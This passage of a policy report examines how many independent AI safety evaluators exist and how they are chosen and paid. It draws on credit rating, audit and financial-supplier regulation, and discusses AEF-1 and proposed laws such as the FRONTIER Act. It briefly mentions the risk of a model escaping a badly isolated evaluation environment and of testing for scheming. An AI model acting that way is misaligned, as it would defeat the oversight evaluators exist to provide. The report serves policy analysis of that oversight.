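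Shared tools also reduce the cost of entry. A new evaluator that uses a free framework can spend its money on experts and private tasks. This can reduce supplier concentration while making evaluators' errors more alike. Suppose a market has three evaluators that use their own tools and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, which makes them worth 2.1 independent estimates. A free shared tool attracts three more evaluators, but all six now use it and the correlation rises to 0.5, so together they are worth only 1.7. The market still has more capacity and more substitutes if one evaluator withdraws, so whether it is better off depends on whether shared errors or reliance on a few suppliers is the greater risk.

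Outsiders can also inspect public tools. If someone finds and reports a fault in an open framework, one correction can reach every user. Outsiders may never see the faults in an evaluator's private software. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends disclosing enough for other evaluators to repeat an evaluation or its methods where feasible.

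The case for sharing tasks is weaker, because a public task can end up in training data. A reasonable compromise would be to share the software, publish the scoring rules and keep some tasks private. At least one evaluator in each important domain should also build its test separately, so that someone can notice when the common method fails. Common reporting templates would help readers compare results, although participants in a discussion described by the UK AISI had not settled how flexible they should be.

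### AEF-1 and the difference between a standard and a test

The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version of AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) on 4 December 2025. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

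Adan and colleagues describe the standard's main conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally have access to its inner workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results, and be open about the methods. Other clauses, quoted by Bak-Coleman, bar the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and require the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist helps readers see whether an evaluation met the conditions.

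AEF-1 is meant to stop a developer from undermining an evaluation by withholding what it requires or influencing its conclusions. It sets a common minimum standard but leaves evaluators in charge of their methods. This allows them to use different methods but doesn't guarantee that they will. Two evaluators could meet all the conditions described here while using the same faulty grader, so a second evaluation could repeat the first one's error.

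Evaluators who follow the same minimum standard can still share its omissions. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not people who have recently left such a company or are discussing a job there. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the employment question was still "No". METR had disclosed the talks, but another organization could give the same answer without disclosing such talks.

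The clause on control also covers only control by the developer under evaluation and does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that ground. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Scientific journals already ask about past interests, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. If the forum added a similar question to its checklist, every evaluator that uses AEF-1 would have to answer it.

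## Whether more evaluators would make evaluation better

Adding evaluators could make testing better or worse, depending largely on who chooses among them. A second capable cyber evaluator would give developers a replacement if the first had to stop work, as Irregular did in 2026. It might also catch the first one's mistakes if it used different methods, and the first might be more careful if a rival could repeat its tests. But a developer could also choose whichever evaluator was less strict with its models.

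### How choice can help or harm

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer could hire evaluators one after another in private and release the model as soon as one clears it. Or it could promise to publish every report and to release the model only if every evaluator clears it.

| Evaluators available | Chance of release if the developer shops around | Chance of release if all must agree |
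|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the evaluators err independently. If they share methods, both columns move back towards 30%. Requiring agreement would also hold up more safe models. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, five evaluators would hold up 41% of them.

Earlier reports show which evaluators are strict, so a developer may be able to find a lenient one without commissioning several reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Confidential contracts make such shopping hard to detect, because a developer can choose not to disclose a report it didn't use.

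Developers don't always want the mildest findings, though. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that alarming results can help a developer, because a finding that a model can plan or hack also advertises its abilities. Dramatic findings also get evaluators more attention. A developer might therefore favour an evaluator that reports impressive capabilities and reassuring safeguards, and competition could push evaluators to report both.

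New evaluators also need staff, and in the short run many would come from existing teams. Suppose only twelve people can run a demanding cyber test, and each test takes four of them. Three organisations with four specialists each could run three tests at once, but if there were six organisations with two each, none could run a test alone.

Finally, every organisation that receives a model with reduced safeguards is another place where an intruder could steal a login or the model could escape a badly isolated environment. This risk depends on how many evaluators have access, not on how many exist. A qualified evaluator on standby would therefore provide a backup with little extra exposure, although it would have to practise on public models to maintain its skills.

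### What a third credit rating agency did to ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Like AI evaluators, they judge complicated things for people who can't inspect them, and are usually chosen by the organisation they judge. The company or government selling the bond usually also pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the US market until Fitch became a serious rival.

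Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, treated Fitch's growth as a natural experiment and used its market share in different industries to measure competition. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and matched bond yields, which reflect the market's judgement of risk, less closely. This suggests that the ratings did not rise simply because companies had become safer.

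One explanation is that an agency with few rivals earns high profits, which it would lose if it ruined its reputation. Rivals reduce those profits and let a dissatisfied issuer go elsewhere. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) cites a 2007 memo in which Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, suggested that competition may penalise quality. The essay also quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. As the head of an incumbent, McDaniel had an interest in arguing against competition, but the study of Fitch supports his claim.

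*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) weakened that support by finding that the earlier result on Fitch's market share was sensitive to controls for industry characteristics. Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. The evidence that a third agency lowered quality is therefore suggestive but far from conclusive.

### When entry improved information

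S&P's entry into insurer ratings, where A.M. Best had been the only agency, had a better result. *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) begins with a model in which a sole agency puts companies of different quality in the same grade, which leaves room for a rival. Suppose the incumbent gives an A to every insurer with a 1% to 3% risk of failure. The safest of them gain nothing from being safer than the rest. If an entrant gives an A only to those below 2%, the safest insurers have a reason to seek its rating as well.

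S&P's entry fitted this pattern. S&P required more than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, and the insurers that sought a second rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade, so some customers evidently wanted a stricter rater. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might want a stricter evaluator for the same reason, but only if its customers or insurers could tell a strict report from a lenient one. Most readers would struggle to do so because evaluators' reports have no common grades.

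A rival can also improve an incumbent's work. Egan-Jones is a small US rating agency that gets most of its business from investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and the market reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, probably because investors could now notice when S&P was slow or generous. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so whatever led it to choose them could explain some of the improvement.

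Incumbent rating agencies in China behaved similarly. When the investor-paid China Bond Rating Company also covered an issuer, the issuer-paid agencies were more likely to downgrade it or less likely to upgrade it, and their ratings were more informative.

These results suggest that a rival paid by someone other than the issuers is more likely to raise standards than one competing for the same issuers' business. But who pays cannot explain everything, because S&P, an issuer-paid agency, was the stricter entrant in insurance. Investor-paid ratings are not always better, either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy.

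According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), investors' own preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, though scrutiny from a company's wider investor base can counteract the bias. An AI evaluator paid by business customers could face similar pressure if those customers had already built products on the model.

More information can also cost more than it is worth. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) models a market in which investor-paid agencies are more accurate than issuer-paid ones. Adding investor-paid ratings still makes society worse off, because the two kinds of agency duplicate each other's work and other investors use the results without paying. Duplication may be more valuable in AI testing, where a missed danger could harm people who never bought anything from the developer,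 but it would still take up the time of scarce experts.

### Ten rating agencies, but a concentrated market

Allowing more suppliers into a market does not guarantee that customers will use them. The US securities regulator (SEC, 2025) reports that S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued 94.15% of all outstanding credit ratings at the end of 2023, compared with 98.8% in 2007. The other seven registered agencies had issued the rest. The same figures give an HHI of about 3,670, equivalent to 2.7 agencies of equal size.

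| Kind of rating | Share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch | HHI | Effective number of agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 94.15% | 3,670 | 2.7 |
| Government securities | 98.86% | 4,270 | 2.3 |
| Corporate issuers | 86.35% | 2,912 | 3.4 |
| Financial institutions | 88.65% | 2,811 | 3.6 |
| Insurance companies | 58.61% | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.24% | 2,168 | 4.6 |

The combined share of the three largest agencies had hardly changed since the end of 2022. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a later staff report, from April 2026, so these are not the latest published shares.

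Smaller agencies have done better in some niches. A.M. Best still has more insurance ratings than any other agency. In 2023, the medium-sized agency KBRA and the larger Fitch each rated all 26 US deals in one type of commercial mortgage security, while S&P and Moody's each rated 13. More than one agency typically rates such a deal, so a newcomer can win work without displacing an incumbent. AI developers could create similar openings by commissioning two evaluators for the same test.

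Encouraging issuers to consider small credit rating agencies seems to do little by itself to reduce concentration. The FCA, the UK regulator, says issuers planning to use two or more agencies should consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market. They don't have to appoint one, but must record their decision if they choose not to. The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* gives an HHI of 2,843, up slightly from 2,789 a year earlier, though the market might have been even more concentrated without the rule.

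Egan-Jones shows how hard it is for a small rating agency to expand. At the end of 2023 it had 20 analysts and 14,249 outstanding ratings. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether it had enough financial and managerial resources to produce ratings "with integrity", according to Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). In August the SEC declined to register it for government and asset-backed securities. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to address any concerns.

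Egan-Jones's independence is also in question. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) cites unnamed people who said the SEC was examining whether the firm and some senior executives had put improper commercial pressure on its ratings. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and even a flawed rival can be useful, since S&P's ratings improved where Egan-Jones provided a comparison.

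Conflicts of interest occur at large agencies too. In their 2024 examinations, SEC staff found that an analyst at one of the three largest had voted on the rating of an issuer whose securities the analyst owned. The agency had reported this itself and eventually dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales talked with an analyst about the need to change many ratings. The agency denied that the employee was trying to influence the ratings, but accepted that the discussion could look improper. Having more agencies would not have prevented either case.

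Credit rating differs from AI evaluation in several ways. Rating agencies give letter grades to thousands of borrowers, and defaults eventually show which agencies were too generous. AI evaluators examine only a few models, which developers soon replace, and the absence of a disaster doesn't show that a model was safe. A lenient evaluator could therefore keep its reputation for much longer than a lenient rating agency. Bond issuers also often need a rating to sell their bonds, while most AI developers can still release a model without an outside evaluation.

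### Company audit after Arthur Andersen

The auditing industry shows what can happen when a concentrated market loses a large supplier. In 2001, five international accounting firms audited almost all the largest listed companies in the US. Arthur Andersen, one of the five, collapsed in 2002 after a criminal case over its work for the energy company Enron. The other four, now known as the Big Four, took on many of its clients and staff.

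In a 2003 study for Congress, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the four largest accounting firms audited more than 78% of US public companies, which accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. The GAO found no evidence that price competition had suffered by then, and it could not establish a clear link between consolidation and audit quality.

When the GAO studied the subject again in 2008, 82% of the large companies it surveyed said they could choose from three or fewer auditors, and about 60% considered competition insufficient. Fees had risen, but the GAO thought other causes could explain this, notably wider audits and more complex accounting rules, and it saw no need for immediate action.

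Large companies had fewer than four real choices partly because conflicts of interest ruled out some firms. An accounting firm that designs a company's financial systems cannot audit them, and some companies avoid a competitor's auditor. The same could happen in AI. If Accenture's commercial work for a developer disqualified it, and concerns about secrets reaching rivals ruled out METR, a list of five evaluators might contain only three that the developer could use.

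Britain's Competition Commission was more critical. In 2013 it found that 31% of the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest listed companies, had kept the same auditor for more than 20 years. It concluded that auditors competed to satisfy company managers rather than the shareholders for whom they wrote their reports. Adding a fifth or sixth large audit firm would not solve this problem, because the new firms would also compete for managers' approval.

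The Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, reported in 2019 that the Big Four audited 97% of the 350 largest listed companies. At least 75% of the four firms' revenue came from other services, such as consulting, which the authority thought diluted their focus on audit quality. It also criticised limited choice, so it saw supplier numbers and incentives as separate problems, both needing attention.

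Neither country's experience shows clearly what changes when five audit firms become four. The US tightened its audit law the same year Andersen collapsed, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Andersen's clients also had advantages that AI developers lack. The remaining firms did the same kind of work to common standards, and many trained accountants could move between them. If Irregular closed, METR and Apollo could not take over its cyber tests the way those firms took over Andersen's audits.

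### Changing who chose and paid auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence about incentives, because researchers assigned them at random. The state required many industrial plants to submit annual pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, and there were many to choose from. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes the two-year trial, which the researchers ran with the state regulator and which involved 473 plants.

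About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

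Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

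Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where their next job no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from selecting more honest people.

The experiment combined random assignment with central payments and repeated measurements, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve on its own. It also did not vary the number of auditors. It does show that a market with many auditors can produce bad reports, and that a regulator can improve those reports without adding auditors.

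The effect of adding evaluators depends on how they are assigned. Suppose evaluators' strictness is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If a developer always picks the mildest, the expected strictness is 50 with one evaluator, 33 with two and 17 with five. If someone else picks at random, it remains 50 however many there are, so adding evaluators provides replacements without lowering standards.

Random assignment would be much harder in AI. Gujarat's auditors measured the same pollutants with instruments, so one auditor could replace another, and a second team could check the readings. AI evaluators specialise, so randomly assigning SecureBio to test for scheming would be pointless. There may be only two or three candidates for a cyber test, and no instrument can check their results afterwards. Gujarat's regulator also had legal power over the plants, while AI developers mostly decide whether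 to admit an evaluator.

### A market with very few buyers

Evaluators that depend on developers have few potential clients, which would make some ordinary safeguards unworkable. In the US, a credit rating agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. An AI evaluator funded only by developers' fees would need at least eleven clients to comply with the same limit. If its clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, the largest would provide at least a sixth of its revenue.

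Even in credit rating, the limit is hard on small firms. In November 2025 a client asked Egan-Jones for more ratings than expected, enough to put the agency over the limit. The SEC (2026) refused to grant an exemption, saying it could not conclude that one was necessary or appropriate in the public interest. Egan-Jones (2026) objected that a small agency's business is naturally more concentrated and that the decision stifles competition. Protecting independence and helping small suppliers can require opposite decisions, and the conflict would be sharper in a market with only a handful of buyers.

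A revenue limit would also miss some important ties. METR would meet the limit because it charges no fees, yet it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since they give it access to models and free computing. According to NPR, METR also said that it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and that it controls its own research methods.

Accenture would pass for a different reason. Even all of the roughly $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, so Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, which small evaluators may not. Its conflict comes from its other business with Anthropic, which a critical report could put at risk along with the evaluation contract. When NPR asked about this conflict, Accenture referred to the two companies' press releases, which did not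 address it, and Anthropic did not respond.

More evaluators could weaken each one's bargaining position. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" and that the outcome depends on which terms evaluators are willing to accept. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 50% chance of refusing a contract that lets the developer hide too much. The developer's chance of finding a willing evaluator is 50% if there is one and 94% if there are four. But even a sole evaluator has little power if the developer can release its model without any outside test.

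### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's embedded programme shows that having several evaluators does not necessarily reduce a developer's control. Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine and could not set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies, so the magazine is not a neutral critic. But the assessors' own announcements confirm that their access differs.

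Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, made a similar criticism. He had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job. He accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but he knows how evaluators worked there.

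Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied to such criticism that assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. Both sides could be right, since an assessor might have everything needed to check one claim but be unable to discover a problem that nobody had listed.

The dispute over redactions is similar. OpenAI removes confidential information before publication, and outsiders cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Apollo's contract reduces this problem by limiting the grounds for removal. If other evaluators' contracts lack such limits, readers would get more reports without the same protection. A developer could also come to prefer evaluators that ask for fewer rights.

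### Where another evaluator would help

The case for adding an evaluator is strongest in cyber testing, where several developers have relied on Irregular and there are few private alternatives. A second team with its own test networks could check Irregular's results and replace it if necessary. It would be less useful if it hired half of Irregular's specialists, rented the same networks or won contracts by accepting worse access. For a full review of a developer's training, which takes months and requires sensitive records, a better-staffed METR or Apollo might be more useful than two new three-person organisations.

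Researchers could test whether developers favour mild evaluators by comparing how often developers rehire evaluators after critical and reassuring reports on the same kind of test. If, for example, developers rehired evaluators after 18 of 20 reassuring reports but only 9 of 20 critical ones, that would be a warning sign, though not proof, because evaluators can become too busy and developers' testing needs can change. The comparison would have to include unpublished reports, since a developer seeking a good result would withhold unfavourable ones.

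## Laws, contracts and funding that could change the supply

By December 2026, governments had done more to raise demand for outside evaluation than to increase the number of organisations that can supply it. The table groups the main measures by what they change.

| Measure | What it changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Demand: annual audits of large developers | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
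| EU code of practice | Demand: outside evaluation of some models | In use since 2025; developers choose whether to sign |
| White House accord | Demand: an external auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| Massachusetts bill | Demand: annual audits and more frequent risk evaluations | Proposed |
| California SB 813 | Entry: state designation of evaluators | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
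| California AB 1405 | Entry: a register of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026; compulsory from 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Demand and entry: audits, and licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Proposed |

None of these measures limits how much a developer may rely on one evaluator. Only the FRONTIER Act would have an official body regularly assess how many evaluators there are and how much work they can do.

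### Measures that raise demand

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether it has followed the law's rules on that framework, which an auditor could do without testing a model.

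The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly loose conditions for auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists as contractors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. If Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in Goodfire in 2025, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. Accenture's position is less clear, because its main ties with Anthropic are commercial contracts and the bill doesn't define "financial interest". From 2029 the state must report each year on safety incidents and possible changes to the law, but it doesn't have to report how many auditors there are or who uses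 them.

The EU code of practice allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The search exception avoids forcing developers to hire weak evaluators, but a developer could set terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report a failed search. Records of failed searches would be some of the best evidence of a shortage, if the European Commission published them.

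The White House accord is the weakest of the measures that would increase demand for evaluations. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

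The Massachusetts bill would create far more work by adding a risk evaluation about every four months on top of the annual audit. The state was still considering such evaluations in October 2026, according to CNBC.

### California's rules for evaluators

California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary.

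The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's methods, technical staff and independence from the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, and must report annually on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of cybersecurity lapses, which might include a failure like Irregular's. Designation could attract some customers even without a mandate, because a court may treat a suitable audit as relevant evidence if someone sues a developer over harm.

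From 2029, AB 1405, a stricter law, will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of a model's hacking ability might not count. The public register will make it easier to count auditors, but not to see how work is divided among them.

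The bill bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. This would have ruled out the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic during a November 2026 assessment, if the assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final summary doesn't include this. A long ban would protect independence, but it might also discourage specialists from becoming auditors, and few people have the skills.

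The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature. Its representative told legislators that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reports. The final timetable partly addresses this concern, because the SB 813 criteria are due a year before registration becomes compulsory. But they are due on the same day that the Illinois audit requirement begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before anyone has used the criteria.

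Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators and set standards for adequate audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The group does not appear to have published its report by the start of December.

Private accreditation could begin sooner than state designation. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme with several levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialities. Endorsements would suit such a specialised market. They also propose a nonprofit that would inspect auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) recommend that someone broker relationships between evaluators and developers.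 This would help newcomers who have the skills but no contacts.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal market with two levels of demand. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit, on terms similar to Illinois's. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months.

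The IVO would have a harder job than a compliance auditor because it would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a critical one.

To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit its methods and the qualifications of its staff, name its subcontractors, and show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole. Illinois requires only that the auditor and the developer have no financial interest in each other. The licence's broader independence requirement could exclude Accenture because of its business with Anthropic. METR might also fail to meet it because of its free access to models and computing, depending on how officials wrote the detailed rules.

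Subcontracting would let small specialists take part without a licence of their own. A general auditing firm could hold the licence and hire SecureBio for biology, while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. But five licensed IVOs could all hire the same cyber team. Officials could spot this by comparing the lists of subcontractors, though the bill doesn't require them to.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entry. Counting only licence holders would miss that shared cyber team, so the GAO could also count subcontractors in each risk domain and apply the removal test to them.

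Officials would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. They would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had recommended a sufficient remedy and the developer had failed to carry it out. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and helped draft the bill, sees revocation and competition between IVOs as ways to keep standards up. But in a concentrated market, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an IVO, and the bill's section on verification has no transition plan for them.

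The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan, and seems to have gone no further. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their plans for AI are still unclear. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs, CNBC reports. The federal bill would override state audit rules, including those in Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

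### When a mandate arrives before the evaluators

A mandate can make evaluation worse if it takes effect before enough qualified people are available. Developers may all turn to the few organisations that are ready, which raises concentration, or regulators may accept weaker evaluators, which lowers standards.

A simple calculation shows how the size of the shortage depends on the law. It assumes that:

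- each law covers eight developers, five of which are in the FRONTIER Act's top category;
- every audit or evaluation takes six people four months, as Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is due to do, so one team can do three a year;
- five qualified teams, or 30 people, are free to do the work.

| Law or bill | Reviews required per year | Teams needed | Share that five teams could complete |
|---|---|---|---|
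| Illinois SB 315 | 8 | 2.7 | 100% |
| FRONTIER Act | 18 | 6 | 83% |
| Massachusetts bill | 32 | 10.7 | 47% |

The FRONTIER figure consists of eight compliance audits and ten IVO reports. The Massachusetts figure is four reviews for each developer.

The figure of five available teams is a guess and may be too high. METR has already promised six people to Anthropic, and Apollo has promised six to OpenAI. If that work takes up two of the five teams, the other three could complete nine reviews a year, enough for Illinois but only half of what the FRONTIER Act would require.

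The calculation may also overstate the work, since a compliance audit could be much quicker than Apollo's assessment. If each review took two months, the five teams could complete 30 of the 32 Massachusetts reviews in a year. But if all eight Illinois developers wanted their audits in the same four months, they would need eight teams instead of three. The state could avoid this shortage by giving developers different deadlines.

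Even a small shortage can greatly increase concentration. Suppose organisation A has three of the five teams, while B and C have one each. If all are fully occupied, the HHI is 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400. If only A has a licence when the IVO requirement begins, it has the whole licensed market and the HHI is 10,000, but A can complete only nine of the ten reports due. The regulator would then have to excuse a developer, let A spend less time on each report, or license an organisation it would otherwise have rejected.

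The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by starting the IVO requirement one year after the government first licenses an IVO with the capacity to accept an engagement. But that year would begin even if the IVO could serve only one of the five developers. A better trigger would be a minimum number of IVOs, with enough combined capacity for all the reports and at least two able to cover each critical domain. Developers could delay the requirement by refusing new evaluators the access they need to qualify, so the Act would also need a date when the requirement starts regardless.

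Waiting for more evaluators before requiring audits discourages new ones, because few people will invest in an auditing business without customers. If the number of teams grew by half each year, five would become 11 in two years, roughly enough for the Massachusetts bill. A law that sets a firm date two years ahead could encourage that growth; Illinois gave almost 18 months' notice.

Having enough evaluators would not guarantee good work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

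### How financial regulators handle critical suppliers

Financial regulators already deal with the problem of many companies depending on the same few technology suppliers. If a large cloud provider fails, dozens of banks could lose their payment systems on the same day.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, addresses supplier concentration in the financial sector. It requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to regulators. Before signing a contract for an important function, a company must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies heavily on that supplier or a closely connected one. It must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own services.

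EU authorities designate some suppliers to financial companies as critical and supervise them directly. They consider how much harm a failure would cause, how many important companies rely on the supplier and how easily those companies could switch. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and fine them for withholding information. As a last resort, national regulators can make a financial company stop using a designated supplier.

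The UK also supervises critical suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules in force since January 2025, designated suppliers must test how they would cope with severe disruption and report major incidents to regulators and affected customers. Banks remain responsible for their own exit plans under separate outsourcing rules.

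Both systems allow some supplier concentration and are designed to make it visible and survivable. Neither limits a supplier's market share or requires every bank to use two suppliers. This approach suits AI evaluation, where a limit on market share could stop the only competent cyber evaluator from working before anyone could replace it.

### What a similar rule would require of an AI developer

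A version of DORA for AI testing could require a developer to:

1. Keep a register of its evaluators in each risk domain, including subcontractors and borrowed test networks, and give it to a regulator.
2. Assess, before hiring an evaluator for a critical test, who could replace it within 20 business days and whether the substitute uses the same tools.
3. Agree terms and complete security checks with a substitute in advance, and rehearse the handover once a year on an older model.
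4. State what it will do if no substitute is ready, including whether it will delay the release.
5. Require its evaluators to report serious faults to the regulator and all affected clients at once, and to keep records that those clients and a replacement can use.

A regulator with registers from all four developers could have identified Google as a client of Irregular in July 2026, weeks before the public learned that Google was affected.

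The regulator could also run the removal test on the combined registers and designate an evaluator as critical if its loss would leave, say, three developers without a substitute. It would then inspect how that evaluator isolates its tests. The paperwork expected of a global cloud provider could overwhelm an evaluator with around 35 staff, so supervision should focus on isolation, security and fault reporting.

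Keeping the register would take little work, because developers already know whom they hire. The rehearsal would take more. Four people working on it for two weeks would use 40 person-days a year for each developer and domain. A more basic problem is that an exit plan can't create a substitute evaluator. If a developer reports that nobody could take over, its only safe plan may be to delay the release, but the regulator would at least know this before the evaluator failed.

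Without waiting for a law, developers could put most of these terms in their next contracts, along with a promise not to stop evaluators from working for competitors.

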